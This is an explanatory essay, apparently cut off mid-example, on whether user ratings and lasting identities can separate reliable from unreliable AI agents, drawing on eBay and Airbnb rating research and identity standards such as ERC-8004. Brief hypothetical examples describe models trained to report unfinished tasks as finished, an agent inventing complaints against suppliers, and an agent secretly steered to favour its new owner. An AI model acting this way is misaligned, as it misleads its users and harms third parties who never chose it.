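# Reputation systems for AI agents: can user choice separate the reliable from the unreliable?

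## What is a reputation system, and why would AI agents need one?

A reputation system collects reports about past conduct, combines them and shows them to people deciding whom to deal with. The seller ratings on eBay are the best-known example. In the past few years, people who build or study AI agents have become interested in the idea. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone, using tools and sometimes money. Agents now take paid work from strangers. Some proposals would give each agent a lasting name and a public record, so that users can choose the reliable ones and the rest lose business.

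Suppose a building-supplies firm with twelve employees receives 400 invoices a month. It wants an agent to check each invoice against its order and flag duplicates, wrong prices and suspicious changes of bank account. An online directory lists three agents the firm has never heard of, Abacus, Birch and Cobalt (all invented for this example). Their prices and descriptions are similar, and each promises 99% accuracy. The firm would like to know how each agent performed the last few hundred times somebody used it.

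### Whose reputation?

An agent runs on a model, the trained network that produces its words and decisions, and many agents can share one model. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, runs it and earns from it; Abacus's operator might be a two-person company that has never trained a model. The user is whoever chooses the agent, in this case the firm, although the firm could send its own buyer agent to choose. A name is the lasting identifier for an agent's track record, which is the stored evidence of what happened when somebody used the agent. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory running behind the name at a given moment, and the operator can change it overnight while keeping the name.

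Now suppose that Abacus and Birch run on the same model, and that one operator runs both Abacus and Cobalt. Abacus misses a duplicate invoice, and the firm pays a supplier twice. If the model misreads scanned tables, Birch has the same fault, and the mistake should count against the model. If the operator has its agents read only the first page to save money, Cobalt is also worth avoiding. If the mistake came from an error in Abacus's own instructions, it should count only against Abacus. If the developer's training methods reward a model for reporting unfinished tasks as finished, users have reason to be wary of that developer's next model too.

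In *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economic theory, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) advise researchers to ask "reputation for what". With AI agents, one also has to ask whose reputation it is. That question hardly comes up with a human bookkeeper, whose skill, memory, bank account and legal responsibility all belong to one person. Designers of AI agents can assign identity, memory, authority, ownership and payment rights separately, and *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) uses this fact as the starting point for rethinking economic institutions.

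Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that firms using copies of the same agent may make correlated mistakes, which do not average out across firms. This partly helps a reputation system, since evidence about one copy is evidence about the others. But a firm that switches from Abacus to Birch after a bad month may get the same fault again if the two are copies of the same agent.

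### The lemons problem

The operators of the three agents probably know roughly how often their agents fail, but the firm has no idea. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how much damage that difference in knowledge can do, using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Only owners know whether their cars are good, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out.

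In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p* (up to 2), the only owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth *p* or less to them, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. A buyer values the average car on offer at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than it costs, so nobody buys. The market collapses because sellers know more than buyers. If sellers knew as little as buyers, both would go by the overall average quality of 1, and any price between 1 and 1.5 would suit both.

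Careful invoice checking costs an operator money too, perhaps for a stronger model and a second pass over every page. A firm that cannot tell careful checking from careless checking will not pay more for it. Akerlof therefore counted the honest trade that never happens as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money taken from cheated buyers.

He also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A small firm may have trouble finding an agent that is guaranteed or licensed. A guarantee is worth only as much as the operator behind it, and Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that agents still lacked the identity and registration systems that human commerce relies on. They added that few legal regimes hold anyone liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, which makes it uncertain who would pay for an agent's surprising mistake.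 A brand name, or something like one, is cheaper to set up.

### When does the user find out?

How much a seller's record can help a buyer depends on when the buyer can judge the quality of what he bought. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before buying, from experience goods, which he has to use before he can judge them. Clothes are search goods, and wine is an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, separate three ways a mechanic can cheat: doing too little to fix the car, replacing parts that were fine, and charging for work he never did. The driver will notice if the car still doesn't start, but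 he may never learn that he paid for parts he didn't need or work that wasn't done.

Agents do all these kinds of work. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier and shows the quotation before it takes a fee is selling a search good. A hotel booking is an experience good, since the traveller finds out on arrival whether the room is there. Code is close to an experience good if the customer already has good tests to run on it. Legal research, tax advice and security reviews are mostly credence goods.

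The invoice check is also a credence good, but only in part. If Abacus flags fourteen invoices, the firm can check those fourteen for false alarms. To count the errors Abacus missed, it would have to go through the rest of the 400, which is the work it was paying to avoid. A five-star review from this firm therefore means that the monthly report looked competent. The firm could do better by adding ten invoices with known errors and counting how many Abacus flags. This takes some extra work, but it turns part of the service into an experience good.

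Two experiments give some reason to worry about the credence class. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 people and found that making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem had a large effect on efficiency, while letting buyers recognise sellers who had served them before had little. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found no consistent effect of reputation on welfare when GPT-5.1 agents played a similar game. In both experiments, each buyer knew only their own history with a seller, so neither tested a shared public record. But the buyers did learn whether their problem had been solved, which the invoice firm may not.

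### Sorting and discipline

Akerlof remarked that a brand name both indicates quality and gives the customer "a means of retaliation". A reputation can likewise direct users to agents that are already better, which is sorting, or make an agent or its operator behave better for fear of losing business, which is discipline. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis trace the two effects to different kinds of uncertainty. A client may not know how able a consultant is, and can learn that from past results. Or the client may know the consultant's ability well enough but be unable to see whether the consultant is working hard, in which case the consultant needs the fear of losing business as a reason to make the effort.

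Tadelis's *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* describes a simple game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer pays $15 in advance for an item worth $25 to her. The seller then either spends $5 to send it or keeps the money. A share *p* of sellers are honest, and the rest are opportunists who send the item only when doing so is more profitable. If there is just one sale, the opportunists keep the money. The buyer therefore gains $10 with probability *p* and loses $15 otherwise, so she should buy only if *p* is at least 0.6.

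Now suppose there is a second sale a month later, and the buyer expects every opportunist to cheat on the first. She will learn from her first purchase which kind of seller she has met, and can then decide whether to come back. If she cares about next month as much as this one, the first purchase is worth the risk with *p* as low as 3/7, or about 0.43. The whole gain comes from sorting, because no seller behaves any better than before.

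Discipline affects how the seller behaves. An opportunist who cheats immediately gets $15 and loses the customer. If he delivers, he gets $10 now and, if a clean first month brings the buyer back, can cheat for $15 next month. Delivering pays as long as a dollar next month is worth at least a third of a dollar to him today. The two effects can also interfere with each other. Once opportunists deliver in the first month, the buyer can no longer use a clean first month to identify honest sellers, and the cheating moves to the last sale.

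The distinction between sorting and discipline matters a good deal for agents. Suppose a model misreads one scanned table in fifty. Losing customers will not make a fixed model read any better, but a record can help the firm choose an agent with a different model. The operator, who chose the model and can replace it, has income to protect. If he replaces it, the old record becomes a poorer guide for sorting, but his fear of losing the name still gives him a reason to do well. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) concluded that more transparent ratings on eBay improved outcomes mainly because sellers behaved better. This is discipline, and it depends on someone behind the name who minds losing it.

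### The case for leaving it to users

In the strongest version of the argument for reputation systems, every agent has a permanent name and a public record of every job it does. Users read the record, or send buyer agents that can read all of it in seconds, and switch to another agent when one fails. Poor agents lose income, so their operators improve them or shut down, while careful operators can charge more for their care. This reverses the lemons problem. Nobody has to define good conduct in advance or rule on disputes, so there is no central judge who could be slow, captured or mistaken.

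History offers some support for reputation systems. Hadfield and Koh point out that merchants privately recorded past behaviour and excluded cheats before there was a regulatory state, and that these arrangements played a significant part in the commercial revolution. They also stress that humans built those institutions for humans, and that markets need many legal rules to work well.

Among current proposals, *The Agent Economy* (2026) comes close to the pure version. It envisages agents that have identities independent of any human operator and build reputations on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls), establishing trust "without central intermediaries". Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for public agent registries, similarly aims to let users choose agents "without pre-existing trust", but client feedback is only one of several methods it offers. RNWY's *AI Reputation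 Systems* describes RepuNet, a system in which agents rate one another from −1 to 1, pass on gossip and drop partners they distrust. Agents that exploit others end up isolated because the rest avoid them, without any authority banning them. RNWY builds identity products for agents, so it has an interest in the idea.

The best-known argument in this area comes from David Brin, a science fiction writer trained as a physicist, in his 2023 WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Brin argues that only accountability has ever curbed the powerful, and that it came from setting rivals such as lawyers and companies against each other. To extend this to AI, he wants each system to be a distinct individual with an address in the real world and a "true name", a term from the novelist Vernor Vinge. Since any ID code can be spoofed, he would anchor the name in a "Soul Kernel" held in one specific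 piece of computer memory, though most of the system's work could happen elsewhere. Clients and rival AIs could check the kernel as they would a driving licence, and "refuse to do business with those who don't verify".

Brin expects such refusals to spread faster than any parliament could legislate, and he doubts that regulation would work alone. But his proposal only partly supports the case for user choice. The boycott he describes applies to AIs that will not identify themselves, while bad conduct by identified AIs is mainly for other AIs to detect and denounce, in return for rewards such as extra memory or processing power. He also assumes "some form of due process", which he declines to design, and he says of the whole scheme, "I don't know that it will work." *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (Brin, 2026) repeats the argument for reciprocal competition. By March 2026,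 according to the notice for an interview with him, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he was calling for a mandatory digital licence for every agent, which would require someone to issue the licences and enforce the mandate.

Chris Riley, who directs the Data Transfer Initiative, instead wants institutions to test and validate software on people's behalf, so that ordinary users need not think about it. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) uses the example of OpenClaw, an assistant that millions of people installed and connected to their email and files. Researchers found that between 12 and 20% of the add-on skills in its repository and similar ones were intentionally harmful. Riley's organisation runs a registry that vets software in this way, so he too has a stake in the answer. Still, OpenClaw's popularity suggests that many users are not cautious judges.

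### What the claim needs

User choice can separate reliable agents from unreliable ones on its own only under certain conditions. One is that agents keep their names. In the invoice firm's case, a bad record does Abacus little harm if it can lose its customers on Friday and return on Monday as Agate. This is called whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies a more calculated form, in which whoever controls an agent exploits its good reputation for one large gain and then re-enters the market under a new identity. A tamper-proof ledger does not prevent this, because an operator who cannot edit the history can still abandon the name.

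The record also has to be a good guide to future performance. Two hundred clean months of checking printed invoices may be weak evidence of how an agent will handle handwritten ones, or any work once the operator has switched to a cheaper model. The reports that make up the record must be honest, so operators must not be able to review themselves under many false identities (a Sybil attack). For credence goods, honesty is not enough, because a sincere customer may not know what he missed. Users must also act on the record. If most firms pick the cheapest of the three agents regardless of the record, neither sorting nor discipline can begin.

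Finally, the harm has to fall on the user. Suppose Cobalt disputes correct invoices with invented complaints, and some suppliers give in and accept less. The firm using Cobalt saves money, renews the contract and leaves a good review. The suppliers, who bear the loss, had no part in choosing Cobalt.

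## How well have ratings worked for human sellers online?

Buyers have publicly rated human sellers online since the 1990s, and researchers have studied eBay's ratings more closely than any other site's. Under eBay's original rules, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale and add a one-line comment. A seller's score was the number of people who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had done so negatively, and eBay displayed it on each of the seller's listings. Buyers usually paid before receiving the item, so they had good reason to check the score.

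### Do buyers pay more for a good name?

Sellers with good ratings often get better prices, but the ratings may not be the reason. Someone who has sold thousands of items has usually also learned to describe them well, answer emails quickly and spell their names correctly so that buyers' searches find them. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 15 studies, nearly all based on ordinary sales data, and found inconsistent results. It also reported the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system.

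One of the team, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He used a random device to decide which lot in each pair to sell through his established account and which through a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks with the same starting price and the same information, and buyers got the same packaging and service from every account. At the time, eBay pursued fraud but did not otherwise penalise sellers with bad records, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of what buyers do on their own.

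Swanson sold 63% of the lots he listed under his own name and 56% of those he listed under new names. After allowing for unsold lots, the team estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots under his established name, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19%. Part of the difference may have come from old customers who remembered Swanson. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on lots under his own name and 11% on the others, counting each bidder once per lot.

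Because the same man ran every account, buyers who paid extra got nothing more for their money. The experiment shows that buyers act on a seller's record, but the record can separate reliable sellers from unreliable ones only if it predicts how they will behave. Resnick and colleagues found some evidence that it does in older eBay data. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints, 0.71% of sales ended in a neutral or negative rating. Among similar sellers who already had exactly one such rating, the figure was 2.5%, although that rests on only seven bad sales out of 280.

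Buyers apparently overlooked negative ratings. In a second experiment, the researchers bought items from three of their own new accounts to leave them one or two negative ratings, and then put 35 more matched pairs of items on sale. The accounts with complaints sold 14 items and the clean ones sold 16, and the complaints had no visible effect on prices. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The planted complaints were also vague and came from accounts with no history. But the researchers suspected that most buyers never saw them, because the listing showed only the net score and buyers had to click to see the details. One account with 14 positive ratings and two complaints had a score of 12, while its clean partner had 11.

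### What a first complaint costs

In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings next to the score. Resnick and colleagues cite an early version of a study by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. The effect of a complaint on a seller's prices could therefore depend on what information eBay displayed.

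*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed individual eBay sellers over time. Sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% on average before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8% afterwards. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave eBay. Buyers imposed these substantial penalties by shopping elsewhere.

Ratings discipline sellers only if sellers also respond to the penalty. Cabral and Hortacsu found that further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first one and did much less damage to sales. They also found that sellers collected more negative ratings just before leaving than over their whole careers. Both findings suggest that sellers take more care while they have a clean record to protect than after they have lost it or when they are about to leave. The second finding fits the simple game in the previous section, in which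 the opportunist cheats on his last sale. But a seller who falls ill, or whose supplier lets him down, would also collect complaints and then leave, without having planned it. Better evidence that ratings discipline sellers comes from a later change in eBay's rules.

### Why almost everyone has top marks

Ratings help users tell good sellers from bad ones only if the two groups get different ratings, and on many platforms they hardly do. In *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, Zervas, Proserpio and Byers examined the ratings of properties worldwide that had at least three reviews. In 2015, 94% of them had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars, and in 2018, 91% did. Airbnb rounded averages to the nearest half star, so nearly all of these properties had one of two ratings.

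The quality of Airbnb's hosts may not fully explain their high ratings. On TripAdvisor, which uses the same five-star scale, only 26% of hotels reached 4.5 stars in 2015. Ratings for TripAdvisor's holiday rentals, a closer comparison, were much more like Airbnb's, with 84% at 4.5 or above. Zervas and colleagues also matched about 2,000 properties listed on both sites and found that 14% more of them reached 4.5 stars on Airbnb than on TripAdvisor. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, so a traveller who compared the same properties on both sites could have ranked them quite differently.

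TripAdvisor's reviews go only one way, but Airbnb's hosts and guests rate each other, so a guest who criticises a host may get a bad review in return. eBay had the same problem, and *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found clear signs of it in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. At that time eBay published each rating as soon as it came in. When both sides left a negative or neutral rating, or one that they later withdrew, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so in less than a day. When a buyer complained but the seller left a positive rating, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first.

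eBay let two traders withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement, to encourage sellers to put things right. The rule also gave sellers a reason to retaliate, because a seller who answered a negative rating with one of his own could offer to withdraw his if the buyer did the same. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, tested such a rule in laboratory markets and found that it made conflicts worse. Traders distorted their ratings for strategic reasons, and both trust and trustworthiness fell.

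eBay asked the three economists for advice on its feedback system, and they compared two remedies. One was to keep both ratings hidden until both sides had submitted them or the deadline had passed, so that neither could react to the other. The other was to add a rating that only buyers could give. RentACoder, a site where customers hired programmers, had switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, although the average rating did not change significantly. On MercadoLivre, eBay's site in Brazil, which also hid ratings at first, 18.7% of the ratings from buyers were negative, neutral or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States. Some of that gap may reflect Brazil's postal service or customs rather than the rules. In their laboratory auctions, where nothing else differed, Bolton and colleagues found that changing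 the flow of feedback could produce more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade.

Removing the chance to retaliate also reduces the number of ratings, because many people leave one in the hope of getting one back. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, they did so after roughly 40% of sales, while on eBay about 70% of traders left feedback.

eBay chose the second remedy and introduced the buyer-only ratings in 2007. In 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. This is the change behind the finding of Klein, Lambertz and Stahl mentioned in the previous section. Buyers reported better experiences afterwards although sellers did not leave the site any faster than before, so most of the gain must have come from discipline and not from the departure of bad sellers. Buyers could apply that discipline only once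 eBay had made it safe for them to complain.

### Inflation without retaliation

Fear of retaliation only partly explains high ratings. In July 2014, Airbnb began hiding reviews until both sides had written one, and the share of five-star ratings fell by just 1.2%, according to research cited in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020). Filippas, Horton and Golden themselves studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. Over six years, the share of workers receiving a five-star rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose on the four other marketplaces for which they could get data.

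To test whether ratings had risen because the work was getting better, Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from the comments employers wrote alongside them. They trained it on comments from an early period, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose, which suggests that employers had become somewhat happier, but the actual ratings rose much more. The researchers attributed more than half of the increase to inflation, meaning that employers gave more stars without being any more satisfied. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 by 2015.

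The platform had also started asking employers for a second rating, which it kept private. Over ten months, the private ratings fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

Then the platform began to show the private ratings to future employers. It released them only as averages over batches, so a worker usually could not tell who had given which rating, and employers had little reason to fear retaliation. The ratings still began to climb at once, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The most likely reason is that employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. When the platform surveyed employers, some said they feared retaliation and others said they did not want to harm the person they were rating (Filippas, Horton and Golden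 2019, an earlier version of the paper).

Kindness explains why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. They rise because the harm a four-star rating does depends on what other workers have. Four stars is respectable when a third of workers get five, but it puts a worker near the bottom when 85% do. An employer who would once have readily given four stars now gives five to avoid doing harm, which makes the next four-star rating more harmful. The researchers see an inherent tension here, since people become less willing to give bad ratings as those ratings matter more.

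Ratings of AI agents may inflate less than ratings of human sellers. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where the relationship is less personal, as when a customer rates a product on Amazon, and few people will worry that a three-star rating might hurt a piece of software. But the two-person company that operates Abacus could still write to its customers about how much a five-star review would mean to it.

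### The customers who say nothing

Buyers are also less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, as Hui, Klein and Stahl note in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024). The evidence for this comes from *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who had access to eBay's internal data. Hui, Klein and Stahl also note that nobody really knows how many sales it takes for a record to reveal what kind of seller someone is.

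eBay's percentage of positive ratings counts only buyers who left a rating, and by that measure the median seller had a perfect 100%. Nosko and Tadelis instead divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, because some of the buyers who left no rating were probably unhappy. Suppose two sellers each have 60 positive ratings and no negative ones, but the first made 80 sales and the second made 120. eBay would show 100% for both, while the new measure gives 75% for the first and 50% for the second. The median seller scored about 67% on the new measure, and scores varied widely. Buyers could not calculate this score from the public ratings because they could not see how many sales had gone unrated.

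Many satisfied customers never leave a rating, but the silence probably hides a good deal of dissatisfaction too. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. Sellers at the time received negative feedback on about 1% of transactions.

Paying people to write reviews has not helped much. Between 2014 and 2016, Airbnb ran an experiment offering guests a $25 coupon for a review. It got more reviews, and they were less favourable on average, but neither Airbnb nor its users benefited much economically.

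### The trade in fake reviews

Sellers can also buy reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio described how this works on Amazon in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022). Sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewers bought the product in the usual way and posted a five-star review, and the sellers then reimbursed them, sometimes adding a small commission.

The researchers tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers bought fake reviews. The products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose briefly. Using a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews, the researchers estimated that the manipulation had a large effect on sales. When sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose and average ratings fell, especially for young products. The researchers concluded that most of the manipulation served low-quality products,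 rather than helping good new ones get noticed, and in these cases the ratings steered customers toward worse products.

Platforms often try to keep out fake reviews by accepting reviews only from buyers. This makes fake reviews more expensive, since the seller has to put through a real order, but the Facebook groups show that many sellers will pay. Resnick's team got round the same rule years earlier by buying postcards from its own accounts to plant its negative ratings. Sites that let anyone post are even easier to manipulate. Filippas and colleagues summarise research on Yelp which found that suspicious restaurant reviews had become more common over time, and that restaurants used them both to hurt competitors and to help themselves. Operators of AI agents can use the same methods, and can also create the reviewers.

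Language models have made fake reviews almost effortless to write. Weiyao Meng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), asked people to tell genuine product reviews from ones that a model had written. They were right 50.8% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and language models given the same task did no better. This probably matters most on sites that do not require a purchase, where the effort of writing a believable review was one of the few remaining obstacles to faking one. Platforms can also no longer rely on the text to catch fakes and have to look at payments, accounts and timing instead.

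Governments have started to outlaw fake reviews specifically. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, and allows fines for knowing violations. In December 2025 the agency warned ten companies that they might be breaking it. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 and required platforms to take reasonable steps against them. In June 2025 Amazon promised the British competition regulator that it would improve its detection of fake reviews and punish businesses that used them. Enforcement depends on finding someone to fine, which is easier when the offender is a registered company than when it is a reviewer in a Facebook group.

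### What the platforms added

Platforms supplement ratings by checking who their sellers are, partly because the law requires it. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces in the United States to verify the contact, bank and tax details of high-volume sellers. These checks give the platform or the police somebody to pursue, and they make it harder for a seller with a bad record to return under a new name. eBay also began to set minimum standards for its sellers and to restrict or suspend those who fell below them. A suspended seller immediately loses all customers on the site, including those who never look at ratings.

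A platform can also use what it knows without publishing it. Nosko and Tadelis tested this on eBay with their measure of positive ratings per sale. For a randomly chosen group of buyers, eBay's search results gave more prominence to sellers who scored well on this measure. These buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. They still chose what to buy, but eBay used information they didn't have to choose which sellers they were likely to see.

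Nosko and Tadelis also explain why a platform might need to step in like this. A buyer who has a bad experience with one seller may conclude that eBay is full of bad sellers and stop using it. The good sellers that the buyer would have gone to next then lose a customer too. Because the bad seller bears only a small part of the damage, losing the customer is too weak a punishment. Someone whose first AI agent botches a job could well likewise give up on agents altogether.

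The best-measured addition to ratings is eBay's buyer guarantee, introduced in 2010. If an item did not arrive or did not match its description, eBay would refund the buyer and could recover the money from the seller. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan, 2016) found that the guarantee reduced the extra amount that sellers with eBay's "Top Rated" badge could charge, since buying from other sellers had become less risky. Low-quality sellers left the market at a higher rate, and the quality of those who remained rose. The paper estimates that the guarantee raised total welfare, meaning the combined gains of everyone trading, by 2.9%. That figure depends on the paper's economic model, but the higher exit rate and better service are what one would expect when sellers have to pay for their own failures.

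These results also differ in how much they depended on buyers and how much on eBay. Buyers rewarded Swanson's reputation and turned away from sellers after a first complaint on their own, although eBay collected the ratings and decided how to display them. Buyers' ratings also improved sellers' behaviour after 2008, but only once eBay had stopped sellers from retaliating. The gains from the guarantee came mostly from eBay's power over the seller's money. A cheated buyer only had to file a claim, and it made no difference whether he left a rating or whether the next customer read it.

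The buyer still had to know that something had gone wrong. Someone who receives a cracked vase can photograph it and send the picture to eBay, but if Abacus misses a duplicate invoice and nobody else notices, the firm will never ask for its money back.

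## How can an agent be given a lasting identity?

eBay could publish a seller's ratings, recover a refund or suspend the seller because every seller had an eBay account. AI agents often have no platform in common. Abacus might find some clients through a directory and deal with others directly, so a record of all its work needs a name that everyone recognises.

An agent's name must be unique, or the invoice firm may read one agent's record and hire another. The operator must also be able to prove that it controls the name, or Birch's operator could pass Birch off as Abacus. The usual proof uses a pair of cryptographic keys. Abacus's operator publishes one and keeps the other secret. When a client sends a random number, the operator's software signs it with the secret key, and the client checks the signature with the published one.

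An identity scheme should also record who is responsible for the agent, so that the firm knows whom to ask for compensation. Someone must be able to revoke a name, for instance after a thief has copied the secret key. Even then, one operator may be able to hold many names unless the issuer checks applicants' identities.

Much of the software that agents use today does not check identities. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 servers that connect agents to outside tools and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks. Sharif's company works on AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

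### What should the name refer to?

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compared these to aircraft IDs, which can identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. An agent's ID would lead to its operator (which they call the deployer), its safety certifications and any known incidents. A user could check the certifications before dealing with the agent, and an investigator would know whom to contact after an accident.

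An ID for each instance helps investigators but is awkward for a reputation system. Suppose Abacus's operator starts a fresh copy of the agent for every monthly job and shuts it down afterwards. If each copy has its own ID, no ID has a record longer than one job. If all the copies share an ID, the firm can look back over several hundred jobs but can't tell from the ID alone which copy made a mistake. Users need a record for the service they are choosing, and investigators also need a way to trace the individual copy.

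Engineers discussed this difference in November 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), a joint session of two working groups looked at the assumptions behind existing identifiers. People had not always been precise about whether an identifier referred to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

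### Building on existing systems

Many of these engineers would rather extend existing standards than invent new ones. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a "workload", the industry's word for a running program, and applies the standards that companies already use to identify workloads. Its authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. According to API Evangelist's summary of an earlier version of the proposal, each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as the workload identity exists.

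This works well inside a company, which can issue and cancel its own identifiers. It also works between companies that have agreed to accept each other's identifiers. A small firm that has never heard of Abacus's operator gets less from it, because it learns only that the operator vouches for its own agent.

In Sharif's design, an outside authority signs an "agent passport", which ties the agent to its public key, a trust level (from unsigned to fully audited) and a status such as active or revoked. Anyone with the authority's public key can check a passport offline, although an offline check can miss a recent revocation. The authority could be a company, a commercial service or a public body, so a passport's reliability depends on how carefully that authority checked the applicant.

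There are many proposals. IETF (2026) minutes from June list seven overlapping drafts on how a person or agent delegates authority, and record that several people were using the same acronym for different agent identity schemes. Someone asked whether they could settle on workload identities "and be done". The US standards agency, NIST, received about 650 responses to a paper it published on the subject in February. A NIST official said that most respondents who took a side preferred to adapt existing standards, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

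The November meeting also had a session on auditing agents. The IETF proposal behind it, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, aims to define common formats for audit records and a way to pass along the relevant details when one agent calls on another. The agenda ruled out presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group, so a finished standard is probably some way off.

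The Agent Name Service builds on the web's domain names, which are already unique, and browsers already check that a site controls the name it uses. In the Fortune article *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues that agents should have the same kind of name. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the service, now a Linux Foundation project.

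Sine gives the example of a supplier that buys an agent that companies use to choose between suppliers. The supplier keeps the agent's name and software but nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Checking the domain name would not reveal the takeover, because the new owner does control the domain. The Agent Name Service is therefore meant to let businesses check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether either has changed. Since the software stays the same in this example, only the ownership record would reveal the takeover, and only if someone keeps it up to date.

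Payment companies have their own approach, "Know Your Agent", named after the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks make before opening an account. One such scheme, KYAPay, puts identity and payment details into signed tokens that a merchant's server can check. Engineers reported on their experience with it at the July meeting of the IETF (2026). Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes another protocol, x401, which lets any online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent's actions.

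These checks mostly protect merchants from dishonest buyers. The invoice firm is the buyer, and it needs to know who the seller is. The same tools could identify Abacus's operator, but a payment company has less reason to require that as long as payments keep coming in.

### One agent's path through ERC-8004

Anyone can get a name under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for public agent registries, without asking a company or government. People from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September it was running on more than twenty networks but was still officially a draft, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from Alchemy, which sells services to people who build on these networks. The standard describes separate registries for identity,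 reputation and validation, each a program that runs on a blockchain.

Suppose Abacus's operator registers the agent on Base, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum. The operator first writes a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other software can reach the agent. The file can also list the kinds of evidence the agent offers, such as client feedback. The operator then puts the file online and sends its location to the Identity Registry.

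The registry then creates a token in the operator's account and gives it the next free number, say 60,214. The token is the same type as the NFTs people use to trade digital art. The number, the blockchain and the registry's address together form a unique name for the agent. Another operator could also put the word "Abacus" in their file, so clients have to identify the agent by its number. Whoever holds the secret key to the account that owns the token controls the name.

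The invoice firm's buyer agent finds number 60,214, reads the file and sees that nobody has reviewed Abacus yet, but hires it anyway. ERC-8004 does not handle messaging or payment, so the two agents exchange invoices and results through a separate protocol, and the firm pays through a separate payment system.

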